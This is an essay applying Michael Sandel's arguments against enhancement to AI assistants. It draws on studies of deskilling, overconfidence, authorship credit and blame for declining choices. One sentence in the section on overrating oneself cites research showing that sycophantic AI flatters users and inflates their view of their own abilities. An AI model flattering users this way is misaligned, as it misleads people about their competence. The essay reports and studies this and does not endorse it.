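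The other reading is that AI assistants feed the wish to have no limits. Someone who can get three years' work done in 11 days may start to feel that they can have any project done just by asking. People interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) did link their use of AI to greater capability, and one American said it "helps me become more capable". But many of their uses, such as writing emails, getting answers to questions and translating documents, involved only a modest kind of mastery.

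A tractor also lets one person do the work of many, but Sandel presumably wouldn't object to tractors, since using one doesn't remake the farmer. So a defender of the second reading has to explain how an AI assistant changes its user's attitude in a way that a tractor doesn't.

If Sumner had hired a hundred contractors and finished the port in the same 11 days, nobody would suspect hubris. But contractors argue, get tired and sometimes refuse, so a manager who deals with them learns something about the limits of her own will. Kahane suggested that parents learn openness more from their child's developing will than from the child's genes, and managers may learn a little of it from employees too. They would learn much less from an assistant that usually does what they ask. This seems the best case for applying Sandel's worry about hyperagency to AI assistants, but it is an inference from his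 argument, and it would weaken if assistants pushed back more often.

There is also evidence that users don't feel like masters. Boyd quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who wrote a cheerful book in 2024 about working alongside AI. By late 2025, Mollick worried that newer systems were turning people from collaborators into "supplicants who receive the output". Both readings can be right, because the same person may control more results while having less to do with how they come about.

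### The achievement gap

John Danaher, who examined Hauskeller's defence of giftedness, wrote *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* with Nyholm in 2021. Philosophers had already discussed responsibility gaps, which arise when an autonomous system does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Danaher and Nyholm describe achievement gaps, in which a machine helps produce something good and nobody seems to deserve the praise. They think this matters because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

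The argument depends on what an achievement is. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines it as competently bringing something about through a difficult process. Winning the lottery takes no competence and tying your shoes isn't difficult, so neither is an achievement. If Claude does the difficult part of a software port, the port may be valuable, and the engineer may in some sense have caused it, but it may not be much of an achievement for the engineer.

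One reply is that AI tools shift the difficulty to other work. People who no longer translate code by hand can attempt projects that used to be out of reach, and those will also be hard. This is probably true for now, and supervising a large piece of work can be exhausting. But the reply holds only if supervision stays difficult, and Mollick complained that a vague request now produces an impressive result.

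Another reply is that people and AI systems achieve things as teams, much as surgeons and nurses do. Nyholm's idea of a group that improves suggests this view. But members of an ordinary team share the praise, and it is unclear whether Claude can deserve any. If it can't, that doesn't increase the engineer's share.

People could also look for achievement outside useful work. Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) makes a case for games, which people play for the difficulty and whose results nobody needs. Lee Sedol is a discouraging example, since he retired and said playing Go had become meaningless for him. But chess players have lost to computers since the 1990s and still play each other in large numbers.

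Sandel thinks the point of sport is excellence rather than striving, so he can't complain merely because the engineer worked less hard. He would have to ask whether the work still displays anyone's gifts. But Bun's users want a program that runs properly, and they don't much care whose gifts it displays. Most work is like that, and the achievement gap is a loss mainly to the people doing it.

They may not notice the loss. Fekete imagines a device that gives someone the exhilaration of finally understanding a mathematical proof when they have understood nothing. Someone who had struggled with the proof for months might reject the feeling outright, while another person might enjoy it for its own sake. Fekete points out that a person can also receive a correct proof from an AI system and understand no more than before.

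### What AI help does to skill

A tutor, unlike an assistant, is meant to leave the pupil able to manage alone. The change happens in the pupil, who does the work of learning, and the limit she overcomes is her own ignorance. A good enough AI tutor therefore has a better claim than an assistant to count as an enhancement on Erler and Müller's test. Yet Sandel has less reason to object to it, because he thinks people ought to cultivate their talents. He could still object to how parents use it. Boyd describes the Alpha School movement, which aims to use AI-generated lesson plans to teach twice as much as an ordinary school in two hours a day, and it is easy to imagine hyperparents filling the rest of the day as well.

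Several researchers have tested whether AI makes people more able on their own. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a standard chatbot, another used a tutor version that gave hints without the answer, and a third had no AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results. Students with the standard chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a test they took alone. Those with the tutor version solved 127 percent more practice problems, but did no better or worse on the test than those without AI.

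Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a loss of the same size among adults in 2026. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to work with or without AI while learning a programming library that was new to them. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI group scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish significantly faster. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about seven times in ten. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

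Other trials have found smaller effects or none. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 308 people had AI help while learning and 277 didn't. When the help stopped, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the test problems, and the others solved 77 percent. By the same calculation, someone from the group without AI would outscore someone from the AI group about 56 times in a hundred, only slightly more often than chance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people diagnosed the cause of a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less educated participants did modestly better if they had used it.

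In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But participants weren't randomly assigned to ask for help, so those who found the puzzles hard may have been the ones who asked. The same doubt applies to comparisons of how developers used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial, because the researchers decided who got the AI but not who delegated to it.

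*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such studies, found effects on unaided ability that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. The best explanation so far is that results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but none of the studies randomly assigned people to do more or less of it, and most were short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that trials like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It cites one observational study of working doctors, who found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. That would be a serious decline, though other things may have changed in the clinics over the same period.

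Sandel ranked the erosion of agency second of the two objections because he saw drugs as high-tech striving. That description fits steroids but not the students who let a chatbot do their practice problems, who seem to have been striving less. For AI assistants, the objection about agency has better evidence, so someone who worries about them has good reason to put it first. The Bun port is partly an exception, since the engineer used Claude to take on a job that few people would have attempted alone.

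The difference between assistant and tutor matters for moral judgement too. Erler and Müller describe how Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, the defender of drugs in sport, proposed an AI adviser that would work out what a person's own values imply and recommend an action. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer an AI that questions people, as Socrates did, and makes them think harder. If people get worse at moral reasoning when someone else does it for them, as they do with algebra, Lara and Deckers have the better design, but none of these trials tested whether that happens.

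### What Sandel has said about AI

Sandel has taught genetic enhancement and AI together for years. In *A Brave New World*, Takahashi described the Tech Ethics course that Sandel and Douglas Melton were teaching at Harvard in 2019, which grew out of their earlier course on biotechnology. It covered gene editing, altered athletes, algorithmic fairness and big data. Sandel said that designer babies had been a fascinating topic but rather distant from students' lives, whereas students used the internet every hour of the day. He also said that "technology is a tool" and that people could use it responsibly only if they reflected on how to use it.

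According to Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024), Sandel spoke to a Harvard audience in January 2024 about four familiar worries about AI, concerning jobs, bias, privacy and democracy, and then asked the broader question in the headline. He showed a video in which he had asked the actor Michael B. Jordan about using AI to bring back Sidney Poitier on film. Jordan objected that it wouldn't be Poitier's free will. Using the same method he had applied to enhancement, Sandel asked him to suppose that Poitier had consented. Jordan was still uneasy, in the end because of "a feeling of authenticity that's not there".

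The answer he drew out was about authenticity, not giftedness. He ended a talk with the same title, which Boyd quotes, with the fear that people will confuse virtual connection with the real thing and so "lose something precious about what it means to be human". The closest anyone at Harvard came to the language of hubris was when a student compared an AI matchmaker's knowledge of its users to the power of God.

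Since then Sandel has talked mostly about work and democracy. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), he discussed what happens to human dignity if AI brings abundance but makes people's labour unnecessary. The economist Daron Acemoglu interviewed him in March 2026, in *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market*. Sandel said that a society could choose to steer innovation towards "enhancing labor" instead of leaving venture capitalists to push it towards automation. He also said that the talents behind success are largely a matter of luck, but he was talking about basketball players' pay and didn't connect the point to AI.

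None of these statements applies the giftedness argument to AI tools. Anybody who says that Sandel thinks chatbot users are guilty of hubris is inferring this, and his preference for technology that makes workers more productive counts against the inference. That preference doesn't settle every case, since the Bun port made one engineer far more productive and also did work that would otherwise have needed a team. The part of *The Case Against Perfection* that does apply to AI tools is the argument about disempowerment, which is close to what he told Acemoglu, that citizens should take back from venture capitalists the power to decide what technology is for.

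Others are now asking about AI the questions that the President's Council on Bioethics asked about drugs. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced a Council on AI Ethics with nineteen members. The editors of The New Atlantis had wanted the White House to create such a body, modelled on the bioethics council, of which Sandel was a member. Boyd's essay, the new council's founding document, shares what it calls Sandel's concern and his approach of starting from unsettling examples. But its main subject is people handing over their understanding, memory and judgement, so it is closer to the worry about agency in *Beyond Therapy* than to Sandel's worry about mastery.

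Boyd comes closest to Sandel when discussing Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame. Simon wrote that ChatGPT had opened up mathematics to her by making practice problems that her screen reader could handle, and that delivery robots had freed her from relying on "the kindness of friends or strangers" for every meal. Boyd calls this good news but worries that society might come to idolise self-reliance and care less about helping people. Sandel also thinks we are better for knowing how much we owe to others. But this is hard to say to Simon, who had to wait for help to get her meals, and people with more choice about relying on others could learn the lesson with less hardship for her.

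## Humility and the belief that one is self-made

Sandel thinks it is good for people to know how much they owe to others, partly because, as he argues in the *Atlantic* essay, they are less prone to hubris when they know they didn't produce their abilities alone. Parenthood is his main example of how people learn this, but the claim covers everyone. He predicts that control over talents would weaken this awareness. If bioengineering turned the "self-made man" from a myth into a fact, people would find it hard to see their talents as gifts they owe to others, and would take the credit themselves.

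Sandel's warning about self-made people could be a prediction about what would be true of enhanced people or about what they would believe. If they really did make themselves, they would be right to say so, just as a woman who built her own house isn't conceited to say she built it. Sandel could still regret the change, because our modesty may have depended on a limit to our power, but he couldn't accuse anyone of a mistake.

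He might instead mean that enhanced people would wrongly believe they had made themselves, which fits what he has said since. When Benjamin Balint interviewed him for the journal Sources in 2021, in *An Interview with Michael Sandel*, Sandel said that people who see success as their own doing forget "the luck and good fortune that helps us on our way". They can only forget luck that they actually had. His examples included Lance Armstrong's doping and people who hope to live forever, and he saw the same ambition at work in Silicon Valley. (He was talking about enhancement, not AI.)

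In the interview, Sandel said that enhancement both draws on and reinforces a picture of people as self-made. He said he had been arguing against this picture since his first book, where he criticised the free-standing self that he finds in Kant and John Rawls. If the belief is that old, enhancement didn't produce it. The essay is consistent with this, since it says only that successful people would become "even more likely than they are now" to think themselves self-made. Testing that prediction takes evidence about how much credit people give themselves when they have had help.

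### More people to thank

The obvious objection is that enhancement ought to leave people more indebted for their talents. If a couple choose an embryo for musical ability, their daughter owes her talent to them, to the clinic, to the scientists who built the genetic score used to choose the embryo, and to the many people whose DNA those scientists compared. Someone with a natural talent can name only her parents, who didn't choose it. Sandel had trouble saying who gives us our talents if God doesn't, but enhanced talents would have identifiable givers.

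Sandel doesn't take this up in the essay, but he could reply that people rarely feel indebted to someone they have paid. A passenger is grateful to the friend who drives her home, but not usually to a taxi driver. Enhancement could therefore increase the number of people who contributed to a talent while reducing the sense of owing them anything. This reply works well for an adult who buys an enhancement, but less well for the daughter, who paid for nothing. Still, heirs know whom to thank for their money, and that doesn't reliably make them humble.

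Sandel could also say that "our" talents means humanity's. He ends the essay with Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist at the California Institute of Technology, who wrote in the late 1960s that Copernicus and Darwin had demoted mankind and that genetics would restore its central place. Sinsheimer thought human beings could be "the agent of transition to a whole new pitch of evolution", which is a clear case of hubris. On this reading no individual would be self-made but the species would be, and the people in danger of hubris are the scientists, firms and parents who do the enhancing. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that enhanced people would be vainer than their neighbours, and Sandel needs that for his prediction about how the successful will see themselves.

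### Four owners of the same memory

Four hypothetical adults can each recite a page after reading it once. Ruth was born with this ability. Omar spent years practising memory techniques. Clara's parents picked her embryo for its memory genes, using screening that, unlike today's, was reliable. At thirty, Leo bought a safe memory drug of a kind that doesn't yet exist.

Ruth did nothing to get her memory. She can take credit for what she does with it, such as learning languages, but if she calls herself self-made, she is wrong about the memory.

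Of the four, Omar has the best claim to being self-made, and Sandel has no complaint against him. He needed a teacher, free evenings and a temperament that let him persist, and he used techniques that other people invented. But he did the practice himself, and without it he would have an ordinary memory.

Clara can claim exactly as much credit for her memory as Ruth can for hers. If Clara knows that her memory came from a clinic, she has less excuse than Ruth for thinking it is her own doing. But because her parents meant her to have it, she lacks Ruth's reason to think that it might just as easily have gone to somebody else. She may therefore feel entitled to it or burdened by it. Either way, her parents are the people most tempted to claim that they made it.

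Leo is the example Sandel needs. He can take credit for the decision, and for the money if he earned it, but he did far less to produce his memory than Omar did, and less than the chemists. Yet he may be more inclined than Ruth or Clara to count it as an achievement, because he remembers deciding to have it.

So enhancement doesn't make Clara or Leo self-made. If Sandel is right about them, it is because they would come to believe, falsely, that they are.

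A fifth person, Nadia, has an ordinary memory and an AI assistant that finds any page she wants. She can take credit for her questions and her judgement of the answers. Engineers she will never meet built the assistant, using text that millions of people wrote for other purposes. The law hasn't settled what she owes them. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, note that developers and the creators of training data may both have rights in what such systems produce. Nadia has more people to thank than anyone else here, but thanking them is harder because she can't name any of them. The assistant hasn't improved her own memory, so she can take credit for a better one only if she loses track of where her own knowledge stops.

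### Winners of a rigged card game

Sandel's belief that successful people overlook their luck has some experimental support, none of it involving enhancement. In *It's not just how the game is played* (2019), Molina, Bucca and Macy had pairs of strangers play a card game that involved almost no skill. About 1,000 people took part online, according to a summary of the same title that two of the researchers wrote for TheScienceBreaker. Each player got nine cards, and whoever got rid of them first won the round. Between rounds the players swapped one or two cards. In one version the winner gave away her weakest cards and received the loser's strongest, in another the loser got this advantage, and in a third the players swapped cards at random. After seven rounds the overall winner got a $5 bonus, and both players said whether the result was fair and whether luck, skill or the rules had mattered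 most.

Associated Press (2019) reported that after seven rounds of a card game, 60 percent of winners thought the game was fair, compared with 30 percent of losers, and that winners cited talent about three times as often as losers did. Since chance and the rules decided who won, winning itself must have changed people's opinions and produced the smugness that Sandel worries about.

But another result counts against his prediction. The gap between winners and losers was widest when players swapped cards at random, and winners became less likely to credit skill as the rules tilted further in their favour. People seem to give their own talent less credit when the help they got is obvious. The genetic lottery is more like the random swap, because nobody sees it happen, while an enhancement is more like a rule that gives you the other player's best cards. The researchers suspect that winners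 and losers may disagree even more in real life, where luck and unequal opportunity are harder to see. By the same reasoning, Ruth should be smugger than Clara, at least while Clara remembers that she was enhanced.

Sandel's best answer is that the players were given their advantage, whereas Leo chose his. People may find it easier to take credit for a result if they did something towards it, however little. Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, tested something close to this with a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. The procedure for picking the dictator involved the participants' own actions, but its outcome was completely random. Participants' views about whether the procedure was legitimate depended on whether it had favoured them.

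Nobody seems to have tested an advantage that people buy, but the card game could easily be adapted to do so. Some players could pay for a better hand out of their fee, others could get one from a partner, and a third group could get one from the shuffle. The game takes almost no skill, so any player who credited their success to talent would be mistaken, and the researchers could see whether buyers made this mistake more often than the rest. But TheScienceBreaker's summary urges caution about applying the results to real inequality, and the same caution applies to enhancement.

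### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People already make Nadia's mistake with search engines, which makes it easier to study. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, ran eight experiments with 1,917 people. Reynolds (2021), in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, describes several of them. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who used Google got more right and also rated their own memory more highly. In another, Google users predicted that they would do better on a second test without outside help, but they did no better than the others.

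People may mistake Google's answers for their own knowledge because a search engine answers quickly and leaves little trace of where the answer came from. In Ward's experiments, the effect was clearest for moderately difficult questions, where people are least sure whether they already knew the answer. Participants asked to write down their own answer before searching were less confident in their memory than those who used Google as usual, and less likely to expect to do well without Google. People were also much more likely to misremember Google's answers as their own knowledge than they were to misremember answers from a Wikipedia page that Ward had linked to directly.

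Sometimes a source leads people to rate their own abilities more highly even if they don't use it. According to the philosophy paper *Too humble for words*, people rate their ability to answer questions unaided more highly when the internet is available, and they think they could explain a natural phenomenon better if they hear that experts understand it.

This is better evidence for Sandel than the card game, because people mistook what others had supplied for their own. However, it has little to do with mastery. Ward's participants weren't trying to remake themselves, and most would presumably have agreed that other people had written the web pages. They lost track of what they owed others on particular questions, but they didn't deny owing others anything.

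### Feeling like the author and signing as one

People can publicly claim credit for text that an AI system wrote. Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to write postcards to a friend as if they were visiting New York, and to post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone and produced three with GPT-3, an early language model, by editing its text, choosing between its texts or accepting one. Most felt that the AI-generated postcards belonged to the AI, but when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI.

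In the second study, the researchers gave 96 people two postcards each. They said that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked authors from a list, and 71 named the AI as an author while 79 named Sasha. So most people shared the credit once they saw it as an option. They were still more likely to credit Sasha, and they felt that the text was more their own when they thought an AI had written it. One participant explained that with a human ghostwriter "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

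The objection that enhancement leaves people with more to be thankful for is weaker in Nadia's case than in Clara's. Nadia deals with her assistant and not with the people whose work went into it, and people overlook a tool more easily than a person. Clara still sees her parents, who will be at her birthday party.

People who sign an AI-written postcard don't necessarily believe they wrote it. Reviewing this research, *Vibe Interventions* (2026) concludes that people can claim authorship of a text without feeling that it is theirs. That feeling tends to grow the more people control a thing, know it closely and put themselves into it. Omar has done all three, but Leo has put in little except money, so he might feel less like the author of his memory than his having chosen it would suggest. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing help lowered people's sense of ownership by 1.03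 and 0.85 points, and personalising the help recovered 0.43, although Draxler and colleagues had found that personalisation made no difference.

Over time, people who work with AI may lose track of which contributions were their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people had trouble recalling this, especially when they had mixed their own work with the AI's, and that they were overconfident. That could lead users to claim too much credit or too little. Some people keep better track, though. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who had seen AI advice became more confident in the AI as well, which suggests that they didn't credit themselves with everything they had learned.

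### Overrating oneself with ChatGPT

People who believe they are self-made believe that they owe nobody for their results. Most of the research on AI users concerns two other beliefs, that a test went well and that they could have done as well alone.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. Before and after the test, they guessed how many problems they would solve with the AI, how many they would solve without it, and how many the AI would solve alone. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier study in which 3,543 people tried the same problems without help.

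| Problems solved, out of 20 | Average guess before | Average guess after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participants without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (the earlier study) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

People overrated their results with ChatGPT by about three and a half points. Their opinion of what they could do alone hardly changed after they used it. If they would have scored 9.45 without help, like the people in the earlier study, they overrated their unaided ability by about 2.2 points, and already did so before using ChatGPT. The other 1.4 points came from overrating how much ChatGPT had added, which they put at 4.9 points when it was about 3.5.

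Participants also guessed that ChatGPT alone would have beaten them and ChatGPT together, which is an odd belief for someone who thinks he is self-made. The answers about ChatGPT alone vary too much for a 20-question test, so a few people must have entered impossible scores, but in the two groups of scorers without this problem, people still put ChatGPT about a third of a point ahead. The 31 participants who described the AI as a partner, with phrases like "we did this", overrated their score by about five points, compared with about four for the 145 who mostly trusted it. The difference could easily be chance, but the partner group's overrating shows that people can share credit and still be overconfident.

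The published version, which appeared in 2025, covers two experiments with some 500 people, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. Participants could earn extra money by accurately judging their performance with AI. They still overestimated it, and those who considered themselves more AI literate did so more.

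Findings from 2026 conflict on whether AI help changes what people think they can do alone. The best evidence that it does is *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), in which 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without it. Players with help finished with more of the 64 discs (an average of 27.26 against 21.52). When the help stopped, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher than the other group rated its own. Players who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it.

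*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points the other way. It asked 704 people, some of whom had worked with AI help, to predict their scores on a final test. Every group underestimated its scores. People who had worked without AI guessed 0.93 of a question too low on average, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant guessed 0.53 too low. The AI users were slightly less modest, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

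Other errors are less closely related to the one Sandel describes. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who had just used AI on simple tasks overestimated how much time it saves, and so gave the tool too much credit. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily, inflated people's opinions of their own abilities. Flattery could make someone vain without giving them any new power, and a company could reduce the flattery without making its assistant less capable.

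Together, the experiments support Sandel's view that people easily overlook the help they have had. They give much less support to his prediction that more control over talents would make this worse, because none of them gave anyone a talent, and in the card game people credited themselves less when the help was obvious.

They also suggest that people can keep the technology and recover some of the awareness. Ward's participants became more realistic about what they knew when they wrote it down before searching. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested several ways of studying with a chatbot on 85 people. Students who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A mode built around explanations involving the student's future self was more tiring, but it brought how much students felt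 they understood closest to how much they actually did. If something similar holds for enhancement, Leo's humility may depend less on whether he bought his memory than on how often he is reminded what his memory was like before.

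## Responsibility for traits that could have been chosen

Sandel expects enhancement to make people responsible for too much, writing in the *Atlantic* essay that "the real problem is the explosion, not the erosion, of responsibility." The objection that enhancement erodes agency implies the opposite, that people will become less responsible for what they do. But once someone can change a trait, leaving it alone is a choice, so parents would have to answer for the traits they failed to select, and athletes for the talents they failed to acquire.

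These two predictions can both be true. The objection about agency concerns the home run that a batter hits on steroids, while Sandel's point concerns the decision whether to take them. A batter who takes steroids may get less credit for hitting the ball, and a teammate who refuses them may get more blame for missing.

Sandel illustrates his prediction with a basketball coach. Today the coach can blame a player who misses a rebound for being out of position, and tomorrow he may blame him for being too short. The example isn't quite right, because growth hormone adds height only while a child is still growing. The player could have done nothing about his height, so any blame would belong to his parents. Harry Brighouse restates the prediction more accurately in a post on Sandel's book, writing that people will come to see other people's talents, or lack of them, as somebody's responsibility.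 He adds that adults will have some responsibility for their own defects too. His favourite example is his own crooked yellow teeth, which he could pay to have fixed but has chosen to keep.

### "Playing naked"

Sandel also cites a real example, saying that players on some baseball teams were criticised for "playing naked" if they took the field without amphetamines or other stimulants. The phrase appears in Sports Illustrated's *Getting Amped* (2002), which describes pills, from caffeine tablets to the amphetamine capsules called greenies, as a routine part of many players' preparation. Sandel uses Pete Rose as his model of grit and asks readers to suppose that Rose had taken performance-enhancing drugs, but the article mentions that Rose had admitted in a 1979 interview to using greenies.

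In Fox Sports' *Steroids, Ken Caminiti and the inside story of the SI article*, the reporter behind a 2002 exposé of steroids in baseball recalls that "playing naked" was "not a compliment". It implied that a player wasn't using everything he could to be at his best. Sandel predicts this kind of blame, though nobody measured how common it was. The head of the players' union said in the Los Angeles Times' *Saying Goodbye to Greenies* that he thought most of what people read about the subject was probably overblown.

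In 2006 Major League Baseball started testing for amphetamines. A first positive test meant counselling, and a second meant a 25-game suspension. A player who refused pills could now point to the rules, and his teammates could hardly fault him for obeying them. An enforced rule can therefore reverse the growth of responsibility by removing the choice, and with it the blame for declining.

### Causing, answering and being blamed

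Sandel uses "responsible" in three senses. Roughly, a person causes an outcome if acting differently would have changed it. She is answerable for it if other people can fairly ask for her reasons, and they blame her for it if they think worse of her because those reasons weren't good enough.

Suppose a couple turn down growth hormone for their healthy son, and he grows up to be five feet four. Parents had no such decision to make before the hormone existed, but now the couple's decision is one of the causes of his height. He can fairly ask them to explain it, so they are answerable to him, though perhaps not to a curious neighbour. If they say that years of injections seemed too much to put a child through for an inch or two, he may well agree and not blame them.

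People who can choose a trait automatically become a cause of the outcome. They are answerable for it only if they knew about the choice, could afford it and owed something to the person asking for an explanation. Whether anyone blames them depends on how people come to view refusing. Sandel moves from causation to blame in a few sentences, as if blame followed automatically. *On Being Genetically "Irresponsible"*, a paper about reproductive decisions, is more cautious. It accepts that nobody could be blamed for a child's genes when nobody could control them, and that accusations of irresponsibility increase with control. But it argues that people should rarely make such accusations, because they depend on complicated assumptions.

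People who do enhance themselves can also become responsible for more. Hartford, Savulescu and Stein observe that responsibility seems to depend on a person's capacities, since we excuse small children for things we would hold against them at fifteen. Leo, the imaginary buyer of a memory drug, could no longer excuse a missed meeting by saying he forgot. His unenhanced colleagues might lose the same excuse because they could have bought the drug.

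It isn't obvious that this added responsibility is bad. Commenting on Brighouse's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka asked whether we would be humbler and closer to one another if we left broken bones to heal badly. He wrote that medicine has already extended responsibility and reduced the role of luck, and he saw nothing bad in that. This is a serious problem for Sandel, who accepts medicine. A parent who refuses a measles vaccine today has to answer for it as no parent did in 1900, but hardly anyone would give up the vaccine to get the old excuse back. In such cases the extra responsibility is just a consequence of being able to help.

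Sandel doesn't make what would be his best reply. A vaccine protects a child whatever other families do, but in an arms race over height no child gains an advantage, and every parent still has a decision to justify. The arms race supports his argument about responsibility more than he recognizes, at least for traits like height. It supports the argument much less for memory, which is useful even if everybody's is good.

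The philosopher Saskia Nagel, whose work John Danaher discusses on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, offers a different reply. She suggests that having more choices may make people less happy, in which case enhancement could harm them just by giving them more to choose from. Researchers can test whether people find such choices a burden.

### Parents who declined a test

Prenatal screening for Down syndrome is the closest thing to an existing test of Sandel's prediction, because it turned something parents used to regard as chance into something they could have known about and acted on. But it isn't enhancement, and it usually offers parents a choice about ending a pregnancy, not about a child's talents.

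Marteau and Drake (1995), in *Attributions for disability*, asked pregnant women, members of the public, geneticists and obstetricians in Germany, Portugal and the UK to read about a mother who had given birth to a child with Down syndrome. In one version she had declined a test, and in the other the hospital had never offered her one. In every group and every country, this difference most influenced how much control and blame participants assigned to her. They thought the mother who declined had control over the outcome, and partly blamed her for it.

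This supports Sandel rather directly, and even doctors reacted the same way as everyone else. Marteau and Drake warned, however, that other researchers needed to check the result against what people say spontaneously. Someone given a blame scale may use it without being inclined to blame anybody in ordinary life.

The parents themselves don't seem to have felt crushed. Hall, Bobrow and Marteau (2000), in *Psychological consequences for parents of false negative results on prenatal screening*, interviewed the parents of 179 children with Down syndrome, aged between two and six. Parents generally adjusted well, whatever their history of screening. The interviewers asked how much they blamed someone else for having a baby with the condition, and the mothers' answers differed by group:

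| Mothers who | Number in the study | Blamed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| declined a test | 34 | 0% |
| were never offered one | 59 | 13% |
| had a test that missed the condition | 86 | 28% |

All of this blame went to health professionals or the health system. Mothers whose test had missed the condition also reported more parenting stress, and had more negative attitudes towards their children, than mothers who had declined the test.

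On Sandel's account, the parents who declined the test should carry the heaviest burden, but they were doing at least as well as the others. They were a self-selected group, as Hall and colleagues point out, and many would never have considered a termination. Parents were also asked about blaming other people, which would have missed guilt. Still, the parents who struggled most were those who had taken the test and got a wrong result. Some mothers blamed someone because no one had offered them a test, and once the test existed, a hospital that didn't offer it had also made a choice.

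This may be a warning for polygenic embryo screening, where wrong predictions will be common. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, cites writers who expect regret, guilt and disappointment among parents who choose an embryo by its score. The Down syndrome study suggests that parents would direct much of their anger at the clinic.

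More recent evidence is mixed. *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test* reports a Dutch survey of 602 women who had accepted this newer test and 129 who had declined it. About 61 percent of the first group and 64 percent of the second disagreed that parents will be judged for having a child with Down syndrome. Women who had declined the test were therefore no more likely to expect blame, but more than a third of each group didn't rule it out. The survey doesn't contradict Marteau and Drake's result, because what people expect from others can differ from what others privately think.

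Some women in China described a much heavier responsibility. In *Decision making on antenatal screening results*, a study of women in Duyun and Shanghai, one group of 22 saw testing as part of being a good mother. One of them asked how a woman who gives birth to an unhealthy baby could be a good mother. Yet these women, most of whom were poorer and less educated, didn't find the decision hard. They saw testing as a duty and hardly as a choice, so Nagel's worry about too many choices doesn't apply to them. Sandel's worry about responsibility does, although the woman who asked the question seemed ready to blame herself for the baby's health whatever she had decided.

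Dutch adults with genetic conditions came closer to Sandel's account. In *An exploration of the perspectives of Dutch adults experiencing a genetic condition*, participants agreed that if parents could edit the genes of embryos, doing nothing would also become a choice, and parents might feel a huge responsibility to choose correctly. Parents can't yet use this technology, so the participants were making a prediction, as Sandel was, though they had more at stake.

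### Blamed for using AI and for not using it

Some employers now hold workers responsible for not using AI assistants, much as Sandel's coach blames a player for being short, though an AI assistant isn't a trait. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected everyone to use AI effectively. Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, and teams would have to show why AI couldn't do the work before they could hire. In June a Microsoft executive, Julia Liuson, told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should count in evaluations. Meta told its employees that it would assess their "AI-driven impact" in reviews from 2026.

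Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went furthest. He said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, then called a Saturday meeting with those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired the rest. Armstrong at least asked for reasons before he blamed anyone, although he allowed little time for it.

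Expecting an engineer to use a tool is less troubling than a coach blaming a player for being short, since the engineer can learn to use the tool but the player can't grow. Employers have always expected people to learn new equipment, and Sandel thinks people should cultivate their abilities. But as in baseball, a tool that starts as an advantage becomes something everyone needs to keep up.

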